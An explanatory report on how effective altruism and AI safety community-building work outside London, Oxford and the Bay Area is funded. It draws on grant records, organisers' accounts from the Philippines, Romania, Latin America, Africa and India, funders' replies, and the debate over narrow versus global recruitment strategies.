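# Funding for effective altruism and AI safety community builders outside the main hubs

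## Who pays for community building, and what the grant records show

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement to find and carry out the ways to do the most good with limited resources. Its early members lived mostly in Britain and the United States. One of the causes they took up is AI safety, the research and policy work meant to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. Community building is paid or volunteer work that brings people into EA or AI safety and helps them start useful careers. A professional EA group usually has one or two full-time staff, who run introductory reading groups, give career advice, organise retreats and support volunteers at nearby universities.

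Many effective altruism and AI safety organisations are based in a few hubs, such as London, Oxford and the San Francisco Bay Area. Organisers in Africa, Latin America, and South and Southeast Asia say grantmakers underfund community building in their countries. Whether they are right depends partly on what "underfund" means, and is hard to check because grant records were not designed for that purpose.

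### The funding channels

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which runs EA conferences and supports local groups, began Community Building Grants in 2018 to pay the organisers of selected groups. CEA stopped taking new applications in August 2020 while it reviewed the programme, and in 2021 it settled on a narrower version. It named 16 priority cities and countries, all in North America, Europe or Australia, because these had the most "highly engaged" EAs. CEA also planned to invest in places that mattered for EA's growth worldwide, but after a preliminary analysis it was confident only about India. On a separate list of 17 priority universities, only the University of Hong Kong was outside the United States and Britain.

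CEA told everyone else to apply to the EA Infrastructure Fund (EAIF), which until then had not funded organisers of local groups. EAIF is part of EA Funds, which collects donations and passes them on. EAIF told applicants in 2021 that any group could still ask CEA for running costs such as room hire and food.

Funding then tightened after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, wiping out the fortune of its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, who had been one of the movement's largest donors. In the EAIF payout report *June 2023*, Barnes and Zhang (2023) counted 264 approvals out of 518 assessed applications in 2022, worth $11.3 million. From January to early June 2023, the fund approved 83 out of 194, worth $2.1 million.

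EA Funds, once part of the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), rejoined it in mid-2025. In spring 2026 EA Funds advertised for one person to run both the EA Infrastructure Fund (EAIF) and the Community Building Grants programme (CBG). By then CEA had reduced CBG to its grants, and coaching, check-ins and the grantees' retreat had ended or passed to others. CEA explained that it wanted programmes it could copy from place to place, and that CBG groups are hard to copy because the best ones work in different ways and depend heavily on who leads them. Coefficient Giving, the large funder called Open Philanthropy until 2025, still pays for the grants from a separate pot. CBG remains closed to new applicants, so the list of places it funds can change only when a group drops out.

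An organiser in Lagos or Manila can therefore apply to EAIF for a salary in 2026 and to CEA for running costs. Coefficient Giving funded some EA groups directly that summer, through a call for proposals on careers that excluded general EA community building. AI safety groups can also apply to the Long-Term Future Fund, which, like EAIF, is part of EA Funds. They have needed it more since early 2024, when EAIF said it would lean away from community building for single causes.

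### What "underfunded" can mean

People in this dispute use the word for at least three complaints, and each calls for different evidence.

- Unequal share: a region gets less money than its share of the world's EA groups or members. Lists of grants and counts of groups are enough to test this.
- Missed grants: good applications fail, or organisers never send them, even though they would clear the funder's own bar (the expected value per dollar that an application must reach). Testing this takes records of refusals, and some idea of who stayed away.
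- Wrong bar: the funder applies its standard consistently, but the standard undervalues work outside the hubs. Grant records can't settle this at all. It turns on what funded groups achieve.

The amount a region receives doesn't show whether funders missed good grants there. A region might get far less than its share because nobody there had a strong proposal, or get exactly its share while its best organisers went unpaid.

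### The 2019 analysis

The most detailed attempt to show that funding was shared unequally dates from late 2019. Its anonymous author disclosed that they had sought money unsuccessfully through one or more of the channels under study and stood to gain if those channels changed.

The author added up about $3.4 million in grants from three programmes: CBG; the community projects in the first round of EA Grants, a CEA programme for individuals and small projects; and the Meta Fund, as EAIF was then called. CEA had not published the size of each CBG grant, so the author estimated these from months of staff time. The author assigned each grant to a place by the recipient's strong ties, past or present, so a grant for an Oxford graduate to work at Harvard counted as Oxford money. By this count, 85% of the money went to Europe, which had 43% of EA groups, and just over half went to people or projects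 tied to Oxford, Cambridge or London.

The coding raises both figures. Nearly $1.1 million of the Meta Fund's money went to 80,000 Hours (which gives career advice), Founders Pledge (which persuades entrepreneurs to donate) and CEA itself. All three had strong ties to London or Oxford but served people in many countries. Without them, Europe's share of the total falls to about 77% and the share tied to Oxford, Cambridge or London to about 28%.

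That is still lopsided, though the largest shortfall was in North America, which had 39% of the groups and got about 10% of the staff time that CBG paid for. The evidence is thinner for the regions at issue here. The spreadsheet lists 390 groups, including 28 in Asia, 10 in South America and 5 in Africa. None of these 43 groups got a CBG grant, although one in India received a small sum for general support that the author left out of the totals.

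If a funder gave out *n* grants at random, with each of the 390 groups equally likely to win each one, the chance that *k* particular groups would all miss out is (1 − *k*/390)^*n*. The spreadsheet has 35 CBG entries, but many are renewals or second posts for the same group, so they cover only 21 different groups, plus a scholarship in Germany. With *n* = 21, Africa and South America together (*k* = 15) would get nothing about 44% of the time, and all three regions (*k* = 43) would get nothing about 9% of the time. These chances are barely lower if no group can win twice. Treating all 35 entries as separate draws lowers them to 25% and just under 2%, but 21 is the better number because a renewal is hardly a fresh draw. The zero for Africa and South America is therefore nearly as likely as not under random selection, and the zero for all three regions is only mildly suspicious.

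Europe's surplus is harder to attribute to chance. Fifteen of the 21 groups were European, and if Europe's fair share is 43%, chance would produce that many or more less than 1% of the time. But this result depends heavily on how fair share is measured. In a survey of group organisers that came out soon after the analysis, European groups had about 57% of the members whom organisers described as highly engaged. If that is the fair share, chance would produce 15 or more European groups about 12% of the time. Europe's 90% share of staff time looks high on either measure, partly because its national groups employed several people each.

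Both yardsticks have a deeper fault because the number of groups and members in a place depends on what funders paid for earlier. A city with a paid organiser in 2018 probably had more members in 2019 than it would have had without one. In its 2021 list, CEA then used the number of engaged EAs to decide where to hire next. When a commenter objected that cities such as Warsaw had as much potential as Prague, CEA's staff agreed and said they had relied on existing numbers everywhere except India. Grants that match current membership may therefore only repeat an earlier imbalance in funding.

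CEA responded to the 2019 analysis by giving its CBG acceptance rates by region. It had accepted 80% of applications from Britain, 60% from the rest of Europe, 50% from the Bay Area, 80% from the rest of the United States and 65 to 70% from everywhere else, counting one application that it passed to another funder. The last category combines Toronto and Melbourne with all of Africa and Asia, so its rate is a poor guide to poorer countries. The regional rates do suggest that the imbalance arose before anyone reviewed an application, since European groups applied more often and for larger sums. The head of the programme said he did not know why they did.

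There are hints in the same exchange. CEA had announced the first round with one post on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, and one in a Facebook group for organisers. About half of all applicants had already spoken with the programme's head, and 70% of them succeeded, compared with 50% of the rest. CEA suggested, plausibly, that people who talk to a grantmaker first get a better sense of whether they fit. That would also put organisers far from Oxford at a disadvantage, even if the review itself were unbiased. The 2019 evidence supports the claim about missed grants better than the headline claim about shares.

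### Grants since 2021

After 2021, EAIF's records matter most for organisers outside the hubs. *September-December 2021* (Daniel, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2022) is the best of these because it names nearly every grant. It covers the first months after CEA's change of policy. The group-organising grants it lists total about $378,000, of which $21,169 went to low- and middle-income countries: $10,000 for an organiser in India, $6,696 for a group in Cameroon and $4,473 for EA Malaysia, largely for work already done.

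The Indian, Cameroonian and Malaysian grants make up 5.6% of the money. They went to 3 of the 32 recipients, or 9%, not far below the 11% of groups that were in Asia, Africa and South America in the 2019 count. The share of money is lower mostly because the grants were smaller. One grant for six months of work at Harvard and MIT was $60,000, almost three times the three grants combined. Some of that difference reflects wages and rents in Boston, so the dollar amounts exaggerate the difference in work funded. But the list also omits larger grants, given elsewhere in the report, to professional groups in Cambridge ($200,000), Norway ($80,740) and Estonia ($34,213). Including them lowers the poorer countries' share to about 3%.

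Grants were also easier to get in these months. Daniel and colleagues put the acceptance rate at 78.5%. It was 51% in 2022 and 43% in early 2023. For mid-June 2023 to March 2024, Zhang, Parikh and colleagues (*March 2024*, 2024) reported a rate of 28%, or 49 of 173 assessed applications. EA groups received 18 of the grants that the fund paid out in that period, worth $456,780. Apart from a few highlighted grants, the breakdown is by type of project, not by country. Besceli (2025), one of EAIF's two managers, published totals of $1.4 million for 2024, of which $375,700 went to EA groups, and $2.4 million for 2025 up to the time of writing. These totals are also not broken down by country. EA groups worldwide that were outside CBG were therefore sharing a few hundred thousand dollars a year from the fund that CEA had sent them to.

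Anyone who wants regional totals has to compile them by hand. EA Funds' *Grants Database* covers 1,591 grants from 2017 to 2025, and users can download it or filter it by fund, date, recipient and size, but not by country. Less information is public about CBG. It paid for 16 groups in 2021, and Effective Ventures Foundation (UK)'s *Trustees' Report for the Year Ended 30 June 2024* (2024), the accounts of the charity that then housed the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), gives a figure of 14 city and national organisers. CEA's CBG page describes a programme "focused on selected locations" and does not list the groups it currently pays. An organiser in Switzerland estimated in 2026 that the world had maybe 40 to 50 full-time equivalents of paid EA community building, in roughly 25 groups. This is an informed guess with no regional split, but at that scale two or three extra salaries in Africa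 would be a noticeable change.

Some of these grants are small, as in Nigeria. Open Philanthropy's *EA Nigeria — Community-building Projects* (2024) records a grant of $9,293 made in November 2024. In the same quarter, EAIF gave about ten times as much, $93,000, towards the first paid chief executive of EA Australia, a grant featured on EA Funds' *Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund* page. The comparison is rough, since the Australian grant pays a senior salary in a rich country and the Nigerian one pays for projects. EAIF also reportedly gave Nigerian organisers $17,600 in 2022, but that figure still needs checking against the fund's database.

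The investigator for Open Philanthropy's grant to EA Nigeria learned of the group while taking part in Meta Charity Funders, a circle of donors who review applications together. Open Philanthropy might never have considered EA Nigeria if the group had not applied to that circle, or if the investigator had not joined it that year.

### What the records leave out

Grant databases list only successful applications. EAIF publishes how many applications it rejects, but not where they came from, so nobody outside the fund can calculate an acceptance rate for Africa or Southeast Asia. CEA's 2019 reply is the closest substitute, but it is now seven years old and concerns a programme closed to newcomers. Outsiders learn about individual rejections when applicants write about them, and those applicants may not be typical.

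Even the records of successful applications are incomplete. Eight of the grantees Zhang and colleagues covered asked for anonymity, and together they had received $521,206, more than a third of the money paid out. Some anonymous entries give the country, as the Indian one did in 2021, but they don't have to.

Grant records don't show applications that were never sent, and there is reason to think these matter. EA Infrastructure Fund's *EAIF isn't currently funding constrained* (November 2024) reported that the fund had $3.3 million in hand, expected to grant about $1.4 million that year, and would not change its immediate decisions if it received more donations. It had been "mostly operating on a passive funding model", assessing the applications it received and doing little to look for others. Staff also said that their bar was higher than in earlier years, though they were quite uncertain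 where to set it, and that they would probably now refuse some projects they had once funded. By May 2025 money was tighter again and the bar had risen slightly.

In 2023, Barnes and Zhang warned that unless donations picked up, EAIF would have to forgo about $3.5 million of grants over the next six months that it considered worth making. That shortage would have hit strong applicants anywhere. In late 2024, by contrast, the fund had money to spare. A good organiser in Nairobi who went unpaid then may never have applied, or may have fallen short of a bar that the fund itself was unsure about. Only the fund's own files could show which was more common.

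## What organisers report, and how grantmakers reply

Few EA Forum posts by organisers about their dealings with funders give amounts, dates and the funder's stated reasons. The account from EA Philippines gives all three.

### EA Philippines

Three Filipinos founded EA Philippines in November 2018, and a CBG grant supported them from late 2020 to the end of 2021. When CEA narrowed that programme, they turned to EAIF, which in February 2022 gave the group $89,350 for a year. The money paid for 2.32 full-time equivalents (FTE) split among five people, one of them close to full time. The grant was over four times the sum of the grants to low- and middle-income countries in EAIF's report on late 2021, so one grant can greatly change a regional total for a few months.

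EAIF funded the group again in 2023, but its last regular grant covered only April to September. According to the group, the fund said in August that it was very short of money and could no longer support some projects it would once have backed. The fund said it would have looked more closely at the group's work if it had more to spend. But it didn't expect a closer look to lead to a renewal, so it gave two months of exit funding instead. EAIF does not seem to have published its own account of the decision.

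The shortage was real, and EAIF's acceptance rate had fallen by almost half since 2022. But the group's account also includes an untested prediction that a proper evaluation would not have saved the grant. Skipping the evaluation spared a small staff some work but left the group with nothing to correct or rebut. When the group later appealed for donations, a commenter asked why EAIF had ended the funding and, if EAIF thought the group wasn't cost-effective enough, why EAIF was wrong. The directors could only relay the August conversation and point to what the group had done.

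In *EA Philippines Needs Your Help!*, posted on 21 March 2024, zianbee, one of the group's two new co-directors, asked for $43,000, or at least $28,000, to run it for a year. Both co-directors would work half time, for 40% less per hour than the group had paid before. They reported that more than 300 people had finished an introductory course with the group or its student chapters, and that the Philippines now had at least 14 EA-aligned organisations, including the AI safety group WhiteBox Research. They did not estimate how many of these organisations would exist without EA Philippines. In *Support a thriving and talented community of EA Filipinos*, on the crowdfunding site Manifund, they also reported that only 40% of the professionals who took an introductory course in 2022 finished it, against a target of 60%.

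EA Philippines (2025) reports that the group raised about $53,500, of which $43,772 came from Meta Charity Funders, the donor circle through which Open Philanthropy came across EA Nigeria. CEA gave about $7,000 for running costs, individuals gave the rest, and EAIF gave nothing. The directors had planned to apply to EAIF in March 2024, but their later account of the fundraising doesn't mention an application, so it is unclear whether EAIF turned them down a second time.

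EA Philippines restarted work in April 2024. It enrolled 30 people in an introductory course, 60% of whom finished, and helped a student start a group in Davao, the country's first outside Metro Manila. It hired a part-time associate that November and still had about $18,700 in August 2025. One co-director has since left the post. *Mapping the most neglected high impact opportunities in the Philippines* (Ackary, 2026) asked for $940 for a separate research project and described EA Philippines as still operating.

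The funding gap delayed EA Philippines, which spent four to five months fundraising and had trouble receiving money because it is not a registered organisation. It blamed another delay of about three months on a change of leaders, after the new executive director resigned within weeks of starting. The board decided against a second search partly because few members had applied the first time. Through 2024 the group ran on less than half the staff time it had under its 2022 grant, and it would like to return to 2 or 2.5 FTE.

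Meta Charity Funders' decision to fund the group is a useful second opinion, but it was assessing new leaders with a new plan at a much lower cost. Its decision is therefore little evidence of whether EAIF was wrong to stop funding the earlier team. Groups in richer countries are also vulnerable to losing their main funder. *Crowdsourced Overview of Funding for Regional Community Building Orgs* (Rockwell, Herbert and Shantyka, 2024), written by organisers in New York, the Netherlands and Sweden, found that most regional groups got 70 to 100% of their money from institutional funders, usually for six to twelve months at a time. Any such group is in trouble when its main funder stops paying. A group in Stockholm may find other donors more easily than one in Manila, but nobody has measured this.

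### Romania

The organiser who started Romania's first EA group in 2020 applied to EAIF twice for full-time pay, first with a general plan and then with one focused on tech professionals. EAIF rejected both with little or no feedback. When the organiser sought more, people asked what Romania's comparative advantage was, and a fund manager said that the country was "not exactly a hub", so funding a group there had a high opportunity cost unless the project was creative. Romania is in the European Union and outside the regions at the centre of this dispute, so the case is more about distance from the hubs than about poverty.

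The organiser complained that if EAIF ranks countries it should say so, because some Romanian members had begun to suspect prejudice and could not check. The organiser did not claim that the country determined the outcome of either application, and there may have been ordinary reasons for refusal. When a draft application for EA Romania went up for public comment as *Request*, a Romanian living in Berlin agreed with another reader that it was perhaps too early to set up a legal entity.

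EAIF does not appear to have answered in public, but other forum users offered guesses. One, who had done a short research project on choosing countries, guessed that the reasoning was somewhat ad hoc and based on a country's size, importance and talent pool, and on how easily a movement could grow there. Another thought that funders would pay for adapting EA to almost any country, and that they might set a higher bar for an obviously important place. This person would not fund a group in Nepal that spent its time directing donations and passing on standard career advice. If EAIF's managers agree, it would help applicants to know that before they write their plans.

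Participants in the same discussion suggested some cheap remedies. EAIF could accept one-paragraph enquiries and reply with a rough chance of success. It could also pay first-time applicants from poorer countries for the time they spend on unsuccessful applications. One commenter put this payment at about $241 for a week's work at the top of the middle-income range.

### Latin America

The complaint from Latin America, which is second-hand, is about the kind of work that funders favour. Its author described two Spanish-speaking organisers who wanted to combine community building with research and projects in two causes in which they had certified expertise. A grantmaker, whom the author did not name, suggested that they translate key EA texts instead, then put their request on hold. Neither organiser had any background in translation, and the community already had a translation project. Others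 urged them to move to a hub for experience and legitimacy. According to the author, the two had met people from Britain and the United States who lacked expertise in the subject, but whom other funders had apparently encouraged to run projects of this kind in Latin America.

When readers pressed for details, the author conceded that the grantmaker had never told the organisers they were unsuited to research, and might have thought they were taking on too much or have been reacting to the collapse of FTX. The author also said that the example was chosen because it left a written record, and that it might not be the most representative. A commenter in Uganda agreed that EA undervalues local knowledge, but added that repeated rejection is normal and that nobody could judge the case without seeing the proposals. No funder was named, so none had much reason to reply.

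The remaining disagreement is a matter of judgement about whether a specialist outside the hubs should do specialist work or spend the time promoting EA in general. EAIF later took a side for its own grants, saying in early 2024 that it would lean away from community building for single causes.

### Africa

In their posts, African members ask for money more often than they report being refused it. The founder of a Somali think tank called for targeted funding for EA groups in Africa. When pressed on what was missing, the founder said that clean water, food and basic healthcare should come before research, an answer that has little to do with paying organisers. A newcomer working on nuclear security proposed innovation and funding programmes for Africans only, arguing that a scorecard designed for American or British projects would shut out promising African ones. The post gave no specific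 cases, and a reader asked for some.

Batungwanayo and Martin, students at two South African universities, wanted an EA Africa initiative, work designed with local partners, funding for economists from developing countries and a conference in Africa. They were most concerned about priorities, because they found AI safety hard to explain to audiences for whom poverty and education are more urgent. At the University of Cape Town, the EA group also competes with charities whose results students can see immediately.

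A Nigerian community builder attributed part of the problem to the members themselves, saying that recent graduates often failed to commit time, lacked confidence or did not work together. Some also struggled with internet access and visas. The organiser asked grantmakers to make better decisions on deserving African projects, but wrote more about training, internships and regional conferences. If this account is right, paying an organiser's salary would help only where the organiser could fix such problems.

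The clearest example of refusal in these accounts comes from a scientist. In *I Am Not a Good Fit*, Nnadi (2025), a microbiologist at Plateau State University in Nigeria, describes applying to EA Funds for career development and to Open Philanthropy, and being turned down by both. Nnadi had helped set up the country's first bank of phages, viruses that kill bacteria, with seed money from another funder. Most grants for basic science require preliminary data, which Nnadi could not produce without a grant. Nnadi also did not find it easy to talk directly with funders. Funders and possible partners often answered that the work was not their priority, which gives an applicant little to act on.

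### South Asia

*Insights from a community builder in India on Effective Altruism* is a first-hand account by an organiser in Kolkata who had no funding after a year of community building, but did not mention applying for any. The organiser criticised CEA's plan to add staff in cities that already had many highly engaged EAs, arguing that people need something to engage with before they can become highly engaged, and that in much of India they have never heard of EA. CEA's staff had conceded a similar point about Warsaw and made an exception for India, but none of this had reached Kolkata. Money may not have been the only obstacle, since most students showed no interest and one college club declined an introductory talk because EA was "almost dead in India".

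The INI team, who ran national conferences in India in 2023 and 2025, are less aggrieved. In *What 300 conversations taught us about community building* they warned newcomers to have savings or income for two years and to expect an uncertain career. They also said that organisers sometimes have to work harder to explain their setting to funders, and that the team would start on this earlier if they began again.

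EA Funds' application form asked people whether they were applying from India or China, because legal and administrative requirements made those reviews longer. When an applicant asked what this meant, other forum users, none of them speaking for the fund, said it was probably India's Foreign Contribution Regulation Act, which restricts money from abroad.

### What EAIF said in 2022

EAIF's fullest replies date from 2022 and went to an organiser in the United States who had been refused full-time pay for a city group. The organiser concluded that EAIF did not want to fund full-time organisers outside the hubs. A grant manager who had not handled the application disagreed, writing that the fund was keen to pay such people and had done so in Italy, the Philippines, Denmark and the Czech Republic. The manager added that EAIF only seemed to prefer part-time work because it funded many university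 groups, whose organisers are students.

The fund's chair then explained how EAIF judged applications. Managers considered the applicant's track record, plans and fit for the job, as well as what had worked in comparable places, and usually interviewed the applicant. A short history of organising did not in itself rule someone out. The chair agreed that one full-time organiser is usually worth more than two at half time, but saw a risk in paying someone full time for a long period, because others in the area might assume that a professional had the work covered, and better projects might never start. EAIF could first test an organiser with a small grant.

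This argument about crowding out is stronger in a city with several capable volunteers than in one with a single candidate. Where nobody else is likely to come forward, a part-time grant mainly limits what that one person can do. The chair acknowledged that an ambitious organiser could often find enough work to be busy full-time.

The organiser also asked how many people had applied from American cities. The chair could not easily get the figure from EAIF's database and estimated it from memory, with 90% confidence that there had been at most ten applications for full-time work with non-university groups since March 2021, and 60% confidence that there had been at most three. The organiser accepted this, said the original claim was probably wrong and promised to encourage others to apply.

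### Which complaints the replies answer

EAIF can partly answer the reports of refusals, because it did fund full-time organisers outside the hubs. However, three of the four countries it named are European, and it stopped funding the group in the fourth a year later. The evidence of refusals is also limited, since EA Philippines' account is the only one of these to document a refusal to a community-building group in a low- or middle-income country. EAIF told EA Philippines that it was short of money. Fifteen months later, on 25 November 2024, it announced that it was not, though with its higher bar it might still have refused the group. The surplus was gone by May 2025, when the fund published *EAIF is now more funding constrained*. Later that year, Besceli's *Marginal funding at EAIF* estimated that the fund would need to raise $1.9 million to give as much in 2026 as in 2025.

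Grantmakers have done more to explain the lack of feedback than to fix it. The American organiser's rejection email had ruled out feedback, and the chair said that staff needed to spend their time deciding applications promptly. By 2025 the pressure seemed lower. A manager at the EA Infrastructure Fund guessed that the median applicant waited about four weeks, and said that the few applicants who asked questions got answers, though sometimes brief ones.

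EAIF has not said whether it ranks countries. In 2022, the grant manager thought it very hard to describe in advance what the fund would support, because so much depends on the place, the person and the plan. That is a fair objection to ranking 200 countries, but a paragraph on what makes a place more or less promising would have answered most of the Romanian complaint. In *Brief updates on EAIF*, a member of the fund's staff reported becoming less keen on written scoring guides, fearing that bad ones would be worse than none and would limit managers' discretion.

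The best evidence for the complaint about personal networks comes from EAIF. In *Ideas EAIF is excited to receive applications for*, Jamie Harris, one of the fund's two managers, says he wrote the post partly because he had met people with suitable projects who did not know they could apply. The fund then spent less than a week of staff time looking for applicants, through direct contact, a forum post and a workshop at a conference in the San Francisco Bay Area. One applicant who said this had persuaded her to apply received $280,265. Outreach can therefore bring in applications for little staff time, but the only event EAIF mentioned was in a hub. Informal contacts also help after a rejection. *Reflections on some experiences in EA*, by an African woman early in her career, asks employers to send general feedback to groups of rejected job candidates, because some have no informal way to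 get any. The grant manager's 2022 invitation to send in quick, speculative drafts helps only people who have heard of the fund.

In *Transitioning the Community Building Grants Program*, which announced the CBG programme's move to EA Funds, Naomi N (2026) acknowledged that grantees will have less contact with their grantmaker and so less insight into how decisions are made. As a result, good ideas could go unfunded and decisions could surprise groups, as had already happened. However, CEA's advertisement for the person who will run both programmes lists explaining grant decisions openly among the duties.

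### Who writes, and who stays silent

From January 2022 to March 2024 EAIF turned down roughly 490 applications of all kinds, and only a handful of those applicants wrote about it at any length. Their posts can't establish a refusal rate for any region, but they can show that something happened at least once, such as EAIF letting a grant lapse without a full evaluation. Accounts with more dates and documents are stronger evidence. Organisers who got what they asked for have little reason to post about it, which makes funders look harsher than they are. But organisers who expect to apply to the same fund again, often the only one open to them, have good reason to keep a grievance to themselves, and nobody knows which effect is larger. EAIF could reduce this uncertainty with a rough count like the one its chair gave the American organiser from memory, but it does not seem to have offered one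 for Africa, Latin America or South Asia.

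## The case for and against paying more, and the evidence that would decide it

Whether funders undervalue work outside the hubs depends on what community building is for and what it produces. *An Elephant in the Community Building room* (Kaleem, 2023) describes two possible strategies. "Global EA" means spreading EA ideas as widely as possible, in the hope of reaching talented people wherever they are. This includes funding groups in countries that are not centres of power and at universities outside the world's top 100 or 200. "Narrow EA" means looking for the few people likely to have great influence and trying to persuade them to use it well.

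Kaleem grew up in South Africa, moved to the United States for university in 2016 and worked mostly with American groups, sometimes on contract for CEA. Kaleem wrote in the post that narrow EA is "probably the thing we should pursue", but later told a commenter that the post had not taken a position. Kaleem suspected the main funders had already chosen the narrow strategy without saying so, and wanted them to be open about it.

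### The premises and the replies

The narrow strategy assumes that influence is concentrated, so one well-placed recruit can matter more than dozens of others. The commenter freedomandutility agreed that Oxford and Harvard should come first, but would put Delhi and Nairobi ahead of Durham, Edinburgh, Sussex and Bristol. They argued that much of the work on pandemics, global health and farmed animals needs local knowledge and access to local governments, and that an official from a very small country can have an outsized say in international bodies. Another commenter, who firmly supported the narrow strategy, had not seen the point about small countries before and thought it very good. These replies mostly accept that influence is concentrated but disagree about where.

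Kaleem also wrote that EA was nowhere near running out of potential recruits in the United States and Britain. Chris Leong, who leaned towards a narrow strategy "but not too narrow", replied that each further graduate of an elite university adds less than the one before. Nobody in the thread offered numbers, but both claims could be true. The two countries could still have many potential recruits even if the next one would add less than the first good recruit in Nairobi.

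The third premise is cost. According to Kaleem, flying someone from South Africa or India to a conference in the United States or Britain often costs about four times as much as a local attendee's travel, and visas add to the cost. This applies to conferences and relocation but has little bearing on an organiser's salary in Manila. When a commenter objected that conferences need not be in the United States or Britain, Kaleem answered that most of the smaller ones already aren't, and that moving a flagship conference to India would mean flying in the Americans and Europeans. Leaving them out would deprive local attendees of the most experienced people.

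Kaleem felt guilty about the cost of moving to Boston, where a local graduate could have done the same work. Two commenters, Linch and Yellow, disagreed that this was a strong objection. Linch estimated that a move costs $5,000 to $100,000 once, while the useful work that follows might last a lifetime. Yellow suspected that the staff time spent finding and vetting a local hire could cost more than the flight. Yellow also argued that if the cost of a move cancels out the value of a new organiser, community building is worth little even when locals do it. Someone else pointed out that the Boston graduate would have had to give up other work. These replies are convincing for a person who moves to take up a job, but weaker for someone who flies to a conference and might one day look for a job.

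By contrast, freedomandutility argued that money goes further in poor countries and should therefore produce more EAs. That follows only if results don't fall as fast as costs.

The last group of replies was about blind spots. The commenter titotal thought that EA was already gaining power over AI, and that if everyone who held that power came from the same privileged minority, they might use it for their own benefit without noticing. Leong would fund some non-Western groups as a check on this. Kaleem asked how non-Western perspectives would help EA if its project is to get the richest and most influential people to solve the most pressing problems. The answers in the thread were general. Yellow observed that community building is so hard to measure that nobody could tell whether including more people was hurting it. For the same reason, nobody could tell whether it was helping.

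Kaleem conceded that there was little empirical evidence for the narrow view, that the post might undervalue diversity and present a false choice, and that it assumed money would stay scarce. That assumption now fits general EA groups better than AI safety. Asya Bergal (2026), in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, reported that Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team, which focuses mostly on AI, gave away over $150 million in 2025. A commenter on Bergal's piece expected much more to come from donors at the AI company Anthropic, and thought good people and projects would then be harder to find than money.

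Nobody in Kaleem's thread wrote as a grantmaker or on behalf of a funder, though several people used pseudonyms and some of them may have worked for one. James Herbert had the impression that Open Philanthropy's longtermist community-building team had based the narrow strategy on research. (Longtermists give great weight to how their actions affect future generations.) The research was most likely a survey that the team ran in 2020 to inform its grants.

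### Open Philanthropy's survey

Between September and November 2020, Open Philanthropy invited 242 people to describe what had led them towards longtermist work, and 217 replied. Staff and well-connected advisers chose people whose careers they thought unusually valuable. Advisers then gave each respondent a weight for the expected value of their career.

Respondents to the *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020* mentioned 66 EA groups (Rose, 2021). Groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard accounted for 44% of the impact that respondents credited to groups, or 53% after weighting. All university groups together accounted for 64% (76% weighted), and city, national and other groups for the remaining 36% (24% weighted).

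This is weaker support for the narrow strategy than it looks, because the method favoured places that already had money and contacts. People unknown to the advisers could not appear, however good their work. Most of the influences dated from 2015 to 2018, and CEA began paying for local organisers only in 2018, so a group in Nairobi had little chance to feature. Rose warned that the groups at the four leading universities were much older than some of their rivals. The figures are also totals, not adjusted for what each group cost or how many people it reached, so a funder can't use them to judge whether the next $50,000 would do more at Harvard or in Nairobi.

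However, Rose wrote in *Introduction & Takeaways* that the distribution of impact across community-building efforts was substantially flatter than the one staff had thought plausible before the survey, in which a few efforts had over 100 times the impact of the rest. The differences were still large. Rose also stressed that the data came mainly from success stories and included little about people who had drifted away.

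Open Philanthropy repeated the survey in 2023. Of 329 respondents, 25% named a university group among the four main influences on their careers, and 7% named a group in a broader category. Bergal cautioned that some respondents came through organisations that do this kind of work, and that people may have named Open Philanthropy's grantees because a funder was asking. The published results have no breakdown by country.

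One of the career stories that Bergal picked to accompany the survey fits both strategies. Ryan Kidd, who directs MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, ranked the EA group he had co-organised at the University of Queensland as his most important influence. He also credited a workshop that brought him on an expensive flight from Australia to California, where he met leading researchers and funders.

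### A worked comparison

Suppose a group outside the hubs costs $43,000 a year, the budget that EA Philippines sought in 2024. Every other number in this example is invented. The group leads to two career changes a year, one of which would not have happened without it. A hub group costs $120,000 and leads to four, again half of them counterfactual. The cost of each counterfactual career change is

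budget ÷ (career changes × counterfactual share) + cost of moving.

| Group | Career changes a year | Counterfactual share | Cost per counterfactual change | With a $20,000 move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distant ($43,000) | 2 | 50% | $43,000 | $63,000 |
| Distant | 1 | 50% | $86,000 | $106,000 |
| Distant | 2 | 75% | $28,700 | $48,700 |
| Hub ($120,000) | 4 | 50% | $60,000 | no move |
| Hub | 4 | 25% | $120,000 | no move |
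| Hub | 6 | 50% | $40,000 | no move |

Under the starting assumptions, the distant group is cheaper if its recruits stay where they are and slightly more expensive if they move. If the funder also pays to move the second recruit, who would have changed career anyway, the figure rises to $83,000. One more or one fewer career change, or a different guess about the counterfactual share, reverses which group is cheaper.

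That share may differ between places. People near hubs often meet the same ideas by several routes. Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, told Bergal about online fiction, a summer programme, the Cambridge EA group and a call with 80,000 Hours, and it is hard to say which of these he could have done without. Someone in Manila may have had only the local group. But Manila has fewer jobs for that person to move into, which would lower the number of career changes.

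The table also counts every career change as equally valuable, which supporters of the narrow strategy dispute. If nobody moves, the gap between $43,000 and $60,000 closes if a hub recruit does 1.4 times as much good as a distant one. Advisers' opinions of individual careers vary by far more than that. In the 2020 survey, most respondents got weights below 100 and a few got much higher ones. Open Philanthropy described these weights as guesses that it would sometimes change a good deal on a second attempt.

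The survey gives a rough dollar value for comparison. Open Philanthropy told advisers to recommend someone only if they would rather keep that person in the field than see $150,000 donated to their second-favourite organisation. If every counterfactual career change met that standard, both groups would be worth funding in every row of the table, and their ranking would matter only when money was short. Many career changes probably don't meet it, and neither side has data on whether those from distant groups meet it less often.

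### Evidence that would change the answer

Acceptance rates by region would be the easiest evidence to publish. EA Funds is the obvious choice to publish them, since it runs EAIF and is taking over CBG. The case for more money would be stronger if managers rejected applications from outside the hubs more often than equally scored applications from the hubs. Equal rates at equal scores would suggest that funders should look for applicants before raising budgets. However, the scores could be biased if managers mark down plans for places they don't know. The numbers would also be small. At EAIF's 2023–24 acceptance rate of 28%, a region with ten applications would get one approval or none about 18% of the time by chance.

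The worked comparison depends on how many participants change careers and what share of those changes would not have happened without the group, which only a follow-up of participants can show. Groups could send everyone who enrols in a course the same short questionnaire after one, two and three years, and a funder or outside evaluator could check the answers. Funders would have good reason to pay more if distant groups cause career changes at or below the hubs' cost per change, and reason to pay less if many people finish a course and then do nothing different.

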